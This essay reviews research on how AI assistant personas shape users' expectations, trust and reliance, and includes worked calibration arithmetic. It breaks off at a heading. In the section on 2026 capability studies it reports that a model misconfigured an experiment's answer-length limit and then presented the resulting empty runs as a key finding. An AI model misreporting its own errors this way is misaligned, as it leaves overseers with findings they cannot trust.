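# Designing AI persona cues so that users' expectations match what the system can do

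## What does an assistant's persona lead people to expect?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks when asked in ordinary language. Most assistants have a persona, which includes a name, a way of writing, often a voice, and sometimes a face or a body. Apple's Siri has a short personal name and a speaking voice. Microsoft's helper in Office 97 was a paperclip with eyes. First-time users have little else to go on, so they treat these features as evidence of what the assistant can do and how far it will act on its own.

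Much of the interest in these features concerns non-human personas, which present the assistant as an animal, an object, a machine, a fictional being or an alien. The hope is that people will not expect human judgment from something that looks like a fox or a lamp, and so will not rely on it too heavily. The persona may instead change only how much people like the assistant. Liking an assistant, believing it and relying on it are different, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from studies that measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

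A persona cue is any feature of an assistant's look, voice, name, wording or movement from which users infer what it is and what it can do. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) sort human-like cues into four kinds. Perceptual cues range from two dots that suggest eyes to a face with realistic muscles. Linguistic cues include the words "I", "please" and "maybe". Behavioural cues are actions, such as adapting to the user or pursuing a goal unprompted. Cognitive cues are displays of reasoning or doubt, so a program that writes "let me think about that" gives one whether or not it then does anything like thinking. Designers add some cues on purpose and others by accident.

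Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intention, feeling or personality, to something that is not human. Xiao and colleagues use the word more broadly to cover the designer's part as well as the user's, but the narrower sense is more useful for asking what users believe. Embodiment means giving an assistant a visible or physical form, from an icon to an animated avatar or a robot. An assistant's form does not determine how much people anthropomorphize it. A plain text box can seem to have a personality, and a cartoon fox that talks about its feelings invites strong anthropomorphism without looking human.

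### Competence, agency and trust

Persona cues shape people's expectations of an assistant's competence and agency, which are easy to confuse. Competence is whether it can do a task well. Agency is how far it acts on its own, including whether it starts work unasked, chooses its own steps, and checks before doing something irreversible. A woman who asks an assistant to tidy a shared folder may be right that it can recognise duplicate files but wrong that it will ask before deleting them. Or she may expect it to keep tidying next week, when it stops as soon as the conversation ends. People usually expect both qualities in a capable colleague, since employers let such colleagues work independently, but the two vary separately in software. For example, a very able chatbot may do nothing until someone types, while a mediocre agent may have permission to send email.

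Trust is a user's belief that the assistant will perform well and act properly. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting the assistant's advice or handing it a task. An office worker facing a deadline may use an answer she only half believes, and a doctor who trusts a diagnostic program may still check its output because a mistake would be serious. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance.

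*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) separates three judgments involved in trusting another person: ability (is this person competent?), integrity (does this person keep to acceptable principles?) and benevolence (does this person mean well by me?). Researchers later applied the same scheme to machines. For an assistant, ability bears most directly on whether the next answer is correct, while integrity and benevolence bear on whether the assistant, or the company behind it, slants the answer. A persona that makes an assistant seem kind could raise users' judgment of its benevolence without changing their judgment of its ability, and a single trust score would not show the difference.

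Overtrust means trusting a system more than its performance on the task warrants. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. A user's expectations are calibrated when the performance they expect on a task matches what the system delivers.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research about people who supervise automated machinery, is the classic account of calibrated trust. Lee and See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible, because people misuse a machine they trust too much and leave a good one idle if they trust it too little. They also saw that an overall match between trust and capability is not enough. For example, a user who correctly expects an assistant to be right about two times in three on average can still be badly wrong about every kind of task.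 Calibrating trust for each task also requires what they called resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether a person attaches trust to a particular function or moment instead of to the machine as a whole.

### How a cue becomes an expectation

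The oldest experimental finding in this field is that people treat computers socially without meaning to. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) tested findings about how people treat one another by replacing one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, participants rated a computer after it tutored them. They gave kinder ratings when they entered them on the same computer than on a different one, much as people soften criticism when its subject is in the room. Related experiments, summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), found that people applied gendered expectations to computers with gender cues and favoured computers that belonged to their own team. Participants did this even while they denied that a computer deserved social treatment. Nass and his colleagues attributed this behaviour to mindlessness, meaning that a social cue sets off a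 well-practised routine before the person has considered whether it fits. Other researchers later replicated some of the findings with voice assistants, according to *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (2021).

The effect may not be permanent. Heyselaar (2023) directly replicated the original study and concluded that the theory "no longer applies to desktop computers" (quoted in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, 2026). *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the result more cautiously, as narrower evidence for the effects, and suggests that they may depend on novelty. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) cites a similar argument, that people respond less socially to a technology once it is in common use. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the core of the theory as still valid,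 with possible limits for desktop PCs, and names the machine's use of language as a key trigger.

These positions are compatible. A desktop computer was strange to many people in 1994 and is ordinary now, while a program that converses fluently still has plenty of what triggers the response. But the replication is a reason for caution about persona research in general. If novelty drives part of the response, an experiment in which people spend ten minutes with an unfamiliar character will tend to overstate the character's effect on them after six months.

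People's courtesy to a computer does not show that they think it is competent or expect it to act on its own. To connect social responses with beliefs about the machine, researchers often turn to the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism in *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007).

The first factor is elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about human beings than about any other kind of agent, so when something looks or behaves a little like a person, they use what they know about people to fill in the rest. A cue can therefore create expectations its designer didn't intend. For example, a voice that sounds like a middle-aged professional leads listeners to apply their beliefs about middle-aged professionals. The second factor is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. Treating a thing as if it had intentions is an easy way to predict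 it, and people are more tempted to do so when it is hard to predict by other means. The third factor is sociality motivation. People who lack human company are more inclined to find company in objects.

Only the first of these depends mainly on what the designer draws or writes. The other two depend on the user's situation, so the same persona can give one person modest expectations and another excessive ones. Because of effectance, users also have a motive to anthropomorphise an assistant whose successes and failures they cannot predict, whatever it looks like.

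*Rise of Machine Agency* (Sundar, 2020) distinguishes two routes by which people form a view of an AI system. On the cue route, they judge it quickly from what the interface shows, such as a label, a face or a list of functions. On the action route, they judge it by giving it work, taking or ceding control, and seeing the results. Using the system can change a first impression, but this takes longer and requires feedback. Someone who asks for a summary of a document she has not read cannot easily tell whether the summary is good, so her first impression of the assistant may persist despite many errors.

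Mao and colleagues tested how much brief cues affect people's impressions of an assistant. They showed 270 American users of the discussion site Reddit a page with an assistant built into it. For some, the assistant only summarised the post. For others, it also tagged the topic and checked facts, and a header stated the number of functions. Half the participants saw a short panel explaining why the assistant had produced its output. Those who saw three functions judged the assistant more versatile. No other main effect of the two displays remained significant after statistical correction, and neither the longer list of functions nor the explanation reliably made the assistant seem more intelligent. With 270 people, the study could have missed a small effect, and a single page gave participants little to judge the assistant on. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any visible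 sign of capability improves people's whole impression of an assistant.

The same participants also rated how human-like the assistant seemed and how much they trusted it. Those who found it more intelligent also tended to find it more human-like and to rate it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence. After the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, human-likeness was reliably associated only with benevolence. The same people gave all these ratings in one sitting, so the results cannot show which judgment led to which, but they are consistent with the suspicion that human-likeness makes an assistant seem well-meaning more than it makes it seem able. The experiments on human-like chatbots record behaviour, so they can address whether human-likeness also changes what people accept from an assistant.

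### When use contradicts the cue

Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of the voice assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana for *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, and found their expectations far out of step with what the systems could do. The assistants had human-sounding voices and told jokes, and people often began with the jokes. Because an assistant could joke, it seemed likely to understand other things too. When it misheard a name or failed to follow a second question, it gave little indication of what had gone wrong or what would have worked instead.

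Many interviewees gave up on harder tasks and used their assistants only for a few simple ones, such as setting timers or asking about the weather. People who had some idea of how the systems worked were more forgiving and more willing to experiment, while others started with less realistic expectations. Luger and Sellen recommended that designers find ways to reveal how capable a system is and reconsider the use of humour, since a joke sets expectations for the rest of the conversation.

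Fourteen interviews cannot establish how common the disappointment was, and the assistants they describe are ten years out of date. Later experimenters have directly varied what users are led to expect, by attaching different metaphors to the same chatbot. The interviews are still useful for showing how expectations changed over time. The persona raised people's expectations for tasks of every kind, and failure then lowered them just as broadly. People went from trusting the assistant too much to trusting it too little, and at neither stage did they have a good picture of which tasks it could handle.

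### Able and uneven: assistants in late 2026

In 2016 a designer could have reduced the gap by making the assistant look less clever. That would not be enough today, because systems are very capable but unevenly so. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are improving rapidly in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that the improvement is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the time horizon was doubling every four months, and its update found some abilities still growing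 exponentially. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so anyone whose idea of an assistant is even two years old now expects far too little.

A time horizon can also lead users to expect too much of a model. It is the task length at which a model fails as often as it succeeds, so a user who hands over a task of that length without checking the result has misread the figure. It also describes work with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On test design, however, newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rate as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

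*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, gave models its own work and graded the output by the standard it would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on well-defined jobs such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A junior researcher capable of running the experiment would probably have caught the mistake, and human-like cues encourage people to expect the same of a model because they assume its skills come in the same combinations as a person's. Epoch also had to drop a basic chart-making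 task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Someone who still redraws every such chart by hand is relying on the model too little.

A general reputation for ability is not enough to establish what a system can do either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up from the next month, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's overall capability index, met the employee standard on any task.

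An AI assistant's success can vary widely between tasks, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeed 79% of the time at checking training runs but fail 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, which means running a finished model. These figures all come from technical research, and the gaps may be larger or smaller in other fields. But the same assistant does both jobs, with the same name and manner. Because a persona normally stays the same across tasks, a cue that raises or lowers expectations will tend to do so for all of them.

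### Why less trust is not better calibrated trust

In an invented example, an assistant gets 90 of 100 type A tasks right and 40 of 100 type B tasks right. Its user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones by looking, so they accept a fixed share of the answers to each type. Accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one counts as a reliance error.

Say the user accepts 85% of the answers of each type, whether they are right or wrong. On average, she accepts 8.5 of the 10 wrong answers on type A and rejects 13.5 of the 90 right ones, which makes 22 errors. On type B she accepts 51 of the 60 wrong answers and rejects 6 of the 40 right ones, which makes 57 errors and brings the total to 79.

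A designer who worries about overtrust now gives the assistant a humbler persona, and the user's acceptance rate falls to 55% on both types. Errors on type B drop to 51, but errors on type A rise to 46 because the user now rejects 40.5 correct answers, and the total rises to 97. If the user instead accepts 90% of the answers on type A and 40% on type B, matching the assistant's record on each, she makes 66 errors.

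| Accepts on A | Accepts on B | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 59.5 | 19.5 | 79 |
| 55% | 55% | 38.5 | 58.5 | 97 |
| 65% | 65% | 45.5 | 45.5 | 91 |
| 90% | 40% | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The third row shows that a user who accepts 65% of everything accepts as many answers in total as one who accepts 90% on A and 40% on B, but makes 25 more errors. The extra errors come entirely from how acceptance is divided between A and B, which is what Lee and See meant by resolution.

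If the assistant is right on a share *p* of tasks and the user accepts a share *a* of its answers, the errors per 100 tasks come to 100 × [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*]. Each extra percentage point of acceptance changes the count by 1 − 2*p*, which removes 0.8 of an error on type A and adds 0.2 on type B. Cutting acceptance by 30 points on both types therefore adds 24 errors on A and removes 6 on B, a net increase of 18. Blanket caution reduces errors only where the assistant is wrong more often than right. A user who knew the two success rates but could not check individual answers would make fewer errors by accepting everything on A and nothing on B, as in the last row, than by matching acceptance to accuracy.

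The humbler persona reduces the number of wrong answers accepted from 59.5 to 38.5, which would look like a success in an experiment that recorded only overreliance. The two kinds of error are not always equally serious, since rejecting a correct translation wastes a few minutes, while accepting a wrong drug dose may kill someone. In the example, the humbler persona prevents 21 wrong acceptances but adds 39 wrong rejections, so it reduces total harm only if a wrong acceptance is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. That will often be true in medicine or law. But the user who accepts 90% on A and 40% on B makes fewer errors of both kinds than the uniformly cautious user, and so does better however the two errors are weighted.

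## What happens when an assistant does better or worse than its persona promised?

The user in that example could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so nothing the assistant did could surprise her. Most people at least sometimes notice when an assistant does better or worse than they expected, and they change their opinion of it. How their opinion changes depends partly on what they expected.

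The usual starting point is expectancy violations theory, which the communication scholar Judee Burgoon began developing in the 1970s to explain how people react when someone stands too close or too far away. A violation is an experience that differs noticeably, for better or worse, from what a person expected. The textbook site A First Look stresses that Burgoon uses "expectancy" to mean what someone predicts, which may differ from what she wants. A customer may want her bank's chatbot to refund a charge while predicting that it will send her a link to a help page. If it sends the link, she is unhappy, but it has not violated her expectations.

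Expectancies come from the context, the relationship between the two parties and the characteristics of the communicator, which for an assistant include its persona cues. When behaviour is unexpected, people judge it positively or negatively, which Burgoon calls its violation valence. If its meaning is unclear, they also consider who did it and how rewarding that person is to deal with. An assistant that asks about someone's weekend may seem friendly if it has been useful for months, and intrusive if it belongs to a debt collector. According to A First Look, the behaviour itself usually matters more than who did it, unless the communicator is exceptionally rewarding or unrewarding. Plain errors, such as booking a flight for the wrong day, need little interpretation, so the persona should matter mainly through the expectation it set beforehand.

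### Assimilation and contrast

Two other theories make opposite predictions about how expectations affect people's later ratings. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expected to see, so a flattering introduction raises the rating. According to contrast theory, they judge the gap between expectation and experience, so the same introduction lowers it.

One formula covers both contrast and assimilation. Let *P* be the rating an assistant would get from someone with no particular expectations, *E* the rating a user expects to give, and *R* the rating she gives. Then *R* = *P* + *c*(*P* − *E*), where *c* is positive for contrast and negative for assimilation. If *P* is 4 out of 5 and *E* is 5, she gives the assistant 3.5 when *c* is 0.5 and 4.5 when *c* is −0.5. Unless *c* is zero, her rating depends partly on what someone told her before she started.

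Scientific American describes an experiment that fits assimilation. Researchers told one group that a chatbot had no motives, a second that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. All three groups talked to the same program for 10 to 30 minutes and then judged it as a mental health companion. Most people in each group reported the kind of experience the researchers had led them to expect. Expectations may have changed the conversations as well as people's perceptions of them, since people who believed the chatbot cared were more positive towards it, and this seems to have affected its replies.

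*Adaptation gap hypothesis* (Komatsu and Yamada, 2011) proposed a version of contrast for robots and other artificial agents. The adaptation gap is the function a user perceives in an agent after an interaction minus the function she expected before it. Komatsu and Yamada predicted that a negative gap would disappoint people and make them stop using the agent, while a positive gap would keep them interested.

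To test this, they had 20 Japanese students play a video game for about ten minutes with a robot beside them. In each of 100 rounds, a coin was hidden in one of three hills, and the robot suggested a hill by barking or beeping once, twice or three times. Half the students had AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and half had a plain machine built from a LEGO MindStorms kit. A hidden experimenter controlled both robots and made each of them right 60% of the time. The choice of robot made no detectable difference to what students expected, how much they liked it or how well they played.

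Whether the robot exceeded or fell short of expectations did make a difference. Nine students thought it had done better than they expected, and their liking for it rose by about 4.9 points on a 63-point scale. Ten thought it had done worse, and their liking fell by about 3.4. But the researchers formed these groups afterwards from the students' own answers, so a student who ended the game in a good mood could have given the robot higher marks for both function and likeability. The students' first impressions also predicted their final ones.

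The gap had no detectable effect on the scores. The pleasantly surprised group averaged 145.9 points and the disappointed group 138.8, a difference that chance could easily produce. A coin earned one point in the first 80 rounds and ten in the last 20, so a student who always followed the robot could expect 0.6 × 280 = 168 points if the robot was equally accurate throughout. Both averages were lower, so both groups evidently overruled a robot that was right almost twice as often as a guess would have been. The students who came to like it more may still have relied on it too little.

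### The toddler and the travel professional

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested assimilation against contrast by changing one sentence that participants read before a text chat. Four groups read that the bot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person, and a fifth group read no metaphor. The researchers chose the metaphors by competence and by warmth, or friendly intent, which are the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. A "trained professional travel assistant" scored high on both, and an "inexperienced teenager" scored low on both. A "shrewd travel executive" seemed competent but cold, and a "toddler" seemed warm but incompetent.

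The 140 participants in the first study then planned a holiday from Montreal, choosing flights and a hotel in New York, Berlin or Paris. They believed they were talking to a program, but five customer-support professionals were typing the replies. These operators did not know which metaphor each participant had read. They answered in a neutral tone from a database of flights and hotels, and said so when they lacked the information. The researchers excluded people who suspected the bot was human.

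| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt, after the chat | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate, after the chat | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People who read no metaphor expected a usability of 2.99, nearly as high as those who expected a competent character. The metaphors therefore mainly lowered expectations, when they suggested incompetence. A 0.69-point difference in expectations was followed by a 0.44-point difference in the opposite direction, which puts *c* in the formula above at roughly 0.6, a substantial contrast effect.

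Khadpe and colleagues argue that people forgive fewer mistakes in a system they expect to be competent. But usability ratings also rose in the high-competence group, from 3.10 before the chat to 3.58 after it, so on average the bot exceeded those participants' expectations too, though by less than in the low-competence group. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of greatly exceeding expectations more clearly than the harm of falling short of them.

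Participants expected more warmth from a bot with a warm metaphor (3.53) than from one with a cold metaphor (2.71), but after the chat the two groups' warmth ratings no longer differed significantly. Those given a warm metaphor still wanted to cooperate more (4.23 against 3.85), wrote more in total and stayed about four minutes longer. Khadpe and colleagues count this as partial support for assimilation, but the support is weak because assimilation should also have appeared in the warmth ratings. The warm metaphors seem to have changed how people treated the bot more than how warm they thought it was.

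In a second study, the researchers recruited 120 people and used five fairly warm metaphors of increasing competence. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. A "middle schooler" did not differ significantly from any of the others on this measure. Only the toddler stood out, so the study gives little reason to think that a modest reduction in apparent competence would help. The toddler may also have scored higher because people enjoyed the idea of a toddler booking flights.

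The third study asked 80 new people how likely they were to try a service with each of the original four metaphors, without letting them use it. The order reversed, with interest averaging 2.95 for the high-competence metaphors and 1.50 for the low-competence ones. The trained professional scored highest at 3.35, while the toddler scored 1.63. The published test statistics imply a somewhat larger sample than 80, but the difference is large enough that this hardly matters.

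The two results are compatible because the metaphor plays a different role before and after people use the service. Before they try a travel service, they have only its description to judge it by, and a bot described as a toddler seems a poor choice for booking flights. Once they have used it, its answers are much better evidence of its ability, and the metaphor matters mainly as the standard they compare those answers with. Participants in the first two studies did not choose their bot, because the researchers paid them to use the one they were assigned. A real service with the toddler persona might get excellent ratings from its users but attract few of them.

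Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting users with a competent metaphor, then lowering expectations as soon as the conversation starts. For instance, an assistant could introduce itself as a trainee who will grow into a professional. That might keep customers, but it gives them accurate information only if the assistant is less able than the advertisement implied and will improve.

### Satisfaction is not calibration

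In these experiments, trained people wrote the bot's replies, and it performed at human level within its database. In the second study, participants who had read no metaphor chose the one that fitted the bot best after chatting with it. On average, they placed its competence at about that of a recent graduate, so by their judgment this was the most accurate description. Yet when the bot was described as a recent graduate, it scored 3.45 on intention to adopt, almost a point lower than when it was described as a toddler. A designer who chose the persona with the best ratings would therefore have chosen the least accurate one.

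The studies also did not test reliance. Participants never had to decide whether to accept a doubtful answer, and the operators did not give wrong answers on purpose. Someone who kept thinking of the bot as a toddler would presumably recheck correct bookings, and accepting fewer answers overall can increase total errors, as the earlier worked example shows. If the system had been much weaker, the toddler persona might have been both the best liked and the most accurate description of it. Khadpe and colleagues say that future experiments should vary the system's actual ability. All seven of their metaphors were human, so animal, object and machine metaphors need separate tests.

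In *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions*, Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021) told some of their 175 participants to expect a human and others to expect a chatbot. All of them then talked to a chatbot with either high or low conversational skill. Participants' expectations affected their ratings beyond the effect of the chatbot's actual performance. Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown* reports a similar effect of visual cues in a camera shop's chat window. Among 141 participants, human-like cues led to more disappointment when the chatbot was not very interactive, while high interactivity made up for an impersonal look.

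Other experiments suggest that performance can matter more than expectations. Lew and Walther (2023) varied how relevant an online shop's replies were to the customer's messages, how quickly they came, and whether the customer believed a human or a chatbot was writing. Fast, relevant replies made both the human and the chatbot seem more credible, though people found the chatbots less socially attractive. Familiar conversational routines explained the results better than expectancy violations did. *When a Chatbot Disappoints You* labeled a chatbot "expert" or "non-expert" and varied whether its emotional support was responsive or generic, so that the support either matched the label or didn't. Responsive feedback improved people's evaluations of the chatbot.

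One explanation for these mixed results is that expectations fill in whatever users cannot observe. A user can easily see whether a travel bot found a hotel with a spa, so she can compare the result with what she expected. Whether a program has empathy is much harder to see, so a description given in advance can determine what she concludes. No experiment here tests this explanation directly, but it would account for contrast in the travel task and assimilation in the mental health one. It would also be a problem for calibration, because a persona that promises too much may never disappoint users who cannot check the assistant's answers.

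### Are people more forgiving of human-like assistants?

The travel bot almost never failed, so those studies cannot show whether human-likeness makes people react more or less strongly to errors. Two well-known sets of experiments on this question had opposite results.

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost human*, gave participants advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Over three experiments, trust in the more human-like agents held up better as reliability fell. The researchers called this trust resilience. It was stronger when participants were more uncertain, and it largely disappeared when the agents used human-like behaviour to repair trust.

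Resilient trust may be good for a company that wants to keep its users, but it is often bad for the users. When advice becomes less reliable, trust should fall, and resilient trust stays too high for longer. The exception is a temporary lapse, after which a user who gave up too quickly would miss good advice. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* predicts more generally that a humanoid appearance may raise the trust people report but should not help them judge when to use the advice, because it carries no information about reliability.

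In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) studied customer service. They began with 461,689 chats between customers of a mobile phone company and a chatbot that had a name, a cartoon face and a list of likes and dislikes. Customers had rated 34,639 of the chats. Among customers who used angry words, those who called the chatbot by its name were less satisfied than those who didn't. There was no such difference among customers who showed no anger. This is only a correlation, and typing a chatbot's name is a rough sign of treating it as human, so the researchers followed up with four experiments.

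Participants in these experiments imagined a problem with a camera order and then contacted either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and wrote as "I". Some read a version with delays and unhelpful phone calls, designed to make them angry. In the first experiment, which left the problem unresolved, angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the automated centre 2.58. Among participants who read the neutral version, the ratings did not differ significantly. When Crolic and colleagues ran the same experiment with a sad scenario, participants gave Jamie 2.53 stars and the automated centre 1.90.

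A later experiment measured expectations directly. On a seven-point scale, participants expected more of Jamie (5.50) than of the automated centre (4.94), but after identical service they rated the two about equally (3.88 and 4.09). The gap between expectation and experience was therefore about twice as large for Jamie, and it was larger for both calm and angry participants. Yet only angry participants became less willing to buy from the company because of Jamie. Contrast alone cannot explain that, since it should have affected both groups. People seem to have punished the company for their disappointment only when they were already looking for someone to blame.

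In another experiment, in which all the participants were angry, the human-like chatbot's disadvantage disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem. In the last experiment, it also disappeared when the chatbot warned people beforehand that it was "just a bot" and might not succeed. But the warning barely changed the average rating of the company, because ratings rose from 3.90 to 4.32 with Jamie, the human-like chatbot, and fell from 4.63 to 4.25 with the automated centre. The warning helped correct the inflated expectations that the persona had created, but there was little sign that it helped otherwise.

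### Reconciling the two results

Anger may partly explain why these findings differ. Crolic and colleagues changed only the customer's mood and found that the penalty appeared with anger and disappeared without it. De Visser and colleagues gave their participants no reason to be angry. But anger cannot be the whole explanation. Mücksch, Papen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me If You Can*, compared a digital human, an AI-driven character that looks and acts much like a person, with an interface in which people clicked on options. People trusted the digital human more than the interface when there were no errors, but errors damaged their trust in the digital human more. The researchers explain that building trust is a social process, and that the digital human had failed at it.

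When people start out trusting a digital human more than a menu of buttons, a larger drop in trust does not show that they end up trusting it less. Similarly, Jamie's rated performance fell further than the automated centre's but ended at about the same level. Researchers who compare drops will tend to conclude that human-likeness makes errors more damaging, while those who compare final levels may find no difference. To judge calibration, they also need to know the system's actual reliability. If people expected too much of the digital human, a sharp fall in trust after an error could bring their trust closer to the level its reliability justifies.

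The two sets of experiments also differ in how the assistant failed. In the advice experiments, reliability declined gradually after a good start, and people were often unsure of the answer themselves, so they could blame a bad recommendation on bad luck. Jamie's customers knew what they had asked for and knew they had not received it. De Visser and colleagues' finding that uncertainty strengthened resilience fits this explanation, but a proper test would need to vary both users' anger and whether the failure was gradual or sudden, and none of these studies did.

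These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because trust resilience has not replicated well. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. As the advice went from always right to always wrong, trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence of resilience for any of them. In the air traffic simulation described in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, making the agent more human-like had no significant effect on trust either, perhaps because its avatar was not human-like enough. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, found that simple human-like cues did not make an automated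 agent seem more human or more trustworthy. The original result may depend on a stronger impression of humanness than a picture and a name can give.

The evidence for the penalty is better but narrower. It comes mainly from imagined complaints, scripted chats and people's opinions of a company. Crolic and colleagues did not measure whether angry customers became better at telling Jamie's good answers from its bad ones.

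### Evidence from newer systems

Crolic and colleagues expected the penalty to fade once chatbots could meet the expectations their personas created. Language models now converse well enough to meet many of those expectations, but they still make errors, often in the same confident tone as their correct answers. Few newer studies closely repeat the earlier designs. The digital human experiment is the closest, and it supports the view that human-likeness makes errors more damaging.

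*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025), however, reviews work in which human-like chatbots seemed more honest and people were readier to forgive their failures. Seeing a chatbot as honest is a judgment of its integrity more than its ability. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found mixed effects of human-likeness on trust. In one experiment it covers, warmth built more trust than competence in human-like chatbots, and the reverse was true in machine-like ones. If that result holds generally, an arithmetic error should reduce trust more in a machine-like persona, and a cold reply should reduce it more in a human-like one.

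How well an apology works after an error also depends on the assistant's persona. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which examines apologies by language-model chatbots, cites a finding by Kim and Song that human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents regained more by blaming circumstances. Neither apology shows whether the error will happen again, so if the fault remains, an apology that suits the persona can lead users to trust the assistant more than they should.

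Warnings have limits as well. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from robots that had introduced themselves as fallible. The advice was random, yet people often reversed their choices when a robot disagreed with them. Human-like social behaviour raised their trust modestly. Jamie's warning had lowered what people said they expected of a chatbot, but the robots' warning did not stop people from deferring to worthless advice. The participants were also very uncertain of their own judgments, which makes a second opinion harder to ignore.

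People may expect different things of the same assistant depending on the topic. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied the warmth, competence and empathy of language models, and predicted that personal topics would make a model seem more human while factual topics would matter more for trust. If so, a persona tested only on travel bookings might raise quite different expectations when someone asks it about a divorce.

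*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) studied people using search tools that answer in conversation. Most had a vague or partly wrong idea of how the tools worked, and they worried about real and imagined limitations. Many compensated by also using ordinary web search. When the interface showed more of what the system was doing, expectation violations became more stable, but satisfaction fell. A company that judged such an interface by satisfaction alone would be inclined to remove it.

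## Does an almost human appearance make people more cautious?

An assistant's face can make people uneasy even when everything the assistant says is correct. Baake, Schmitt and Metag, in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, describe the idea that this discomfort protects people by making them examine the assistant's information more carefully. If so, a slightly unconvincing face could reduce overtrust without extra work for the designer.

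The discomfort is known as the uncanny valley, a proposed dip in liking for figures that look or act almost human. Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, suggested it in a 1970 essay whose authorised English translation is *The Uncanny Valley* (2012). He imagined a graph of how people respond to robots as the robots become more human-like. The curve rises at first, drops sharply when the resemblance is close enough for the remaining faults to disturb people, and recovers only when the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person.

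Mori drew the graph as a hypothesis, without measurements. According to *No Place for Robots*, one of his examples was a robot at Expo '70 with 29 artificial muscles in its face. Its inventor had explained that a smile depends on speed and becomes a creepy grin if the mouth moves too slowly. MacDorman (2025) explains in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* that Mori distinguished industrial robots, humanoids, androids and real people, and thought that only humanoids could win affection without the risk of seeming eerie.

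Mori labelled the vertical axis of his graph *shinwakan*, an unusual Japanese word that English writers have translated as "familiarity", "likableness", "comfort level" and "affinity", according to Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation*. The first English version was done in a hurry in 2005. These words describe different reactions, and researchers tend to measure whichever one they have adopted. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, people met robots face to face several times, and their ratings of eeriness and likeability were not significantly correlated. None of the translations means trust, so a dip on Mori's graph would not in itself show that people accept less advice.

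### What it takes to show a valley

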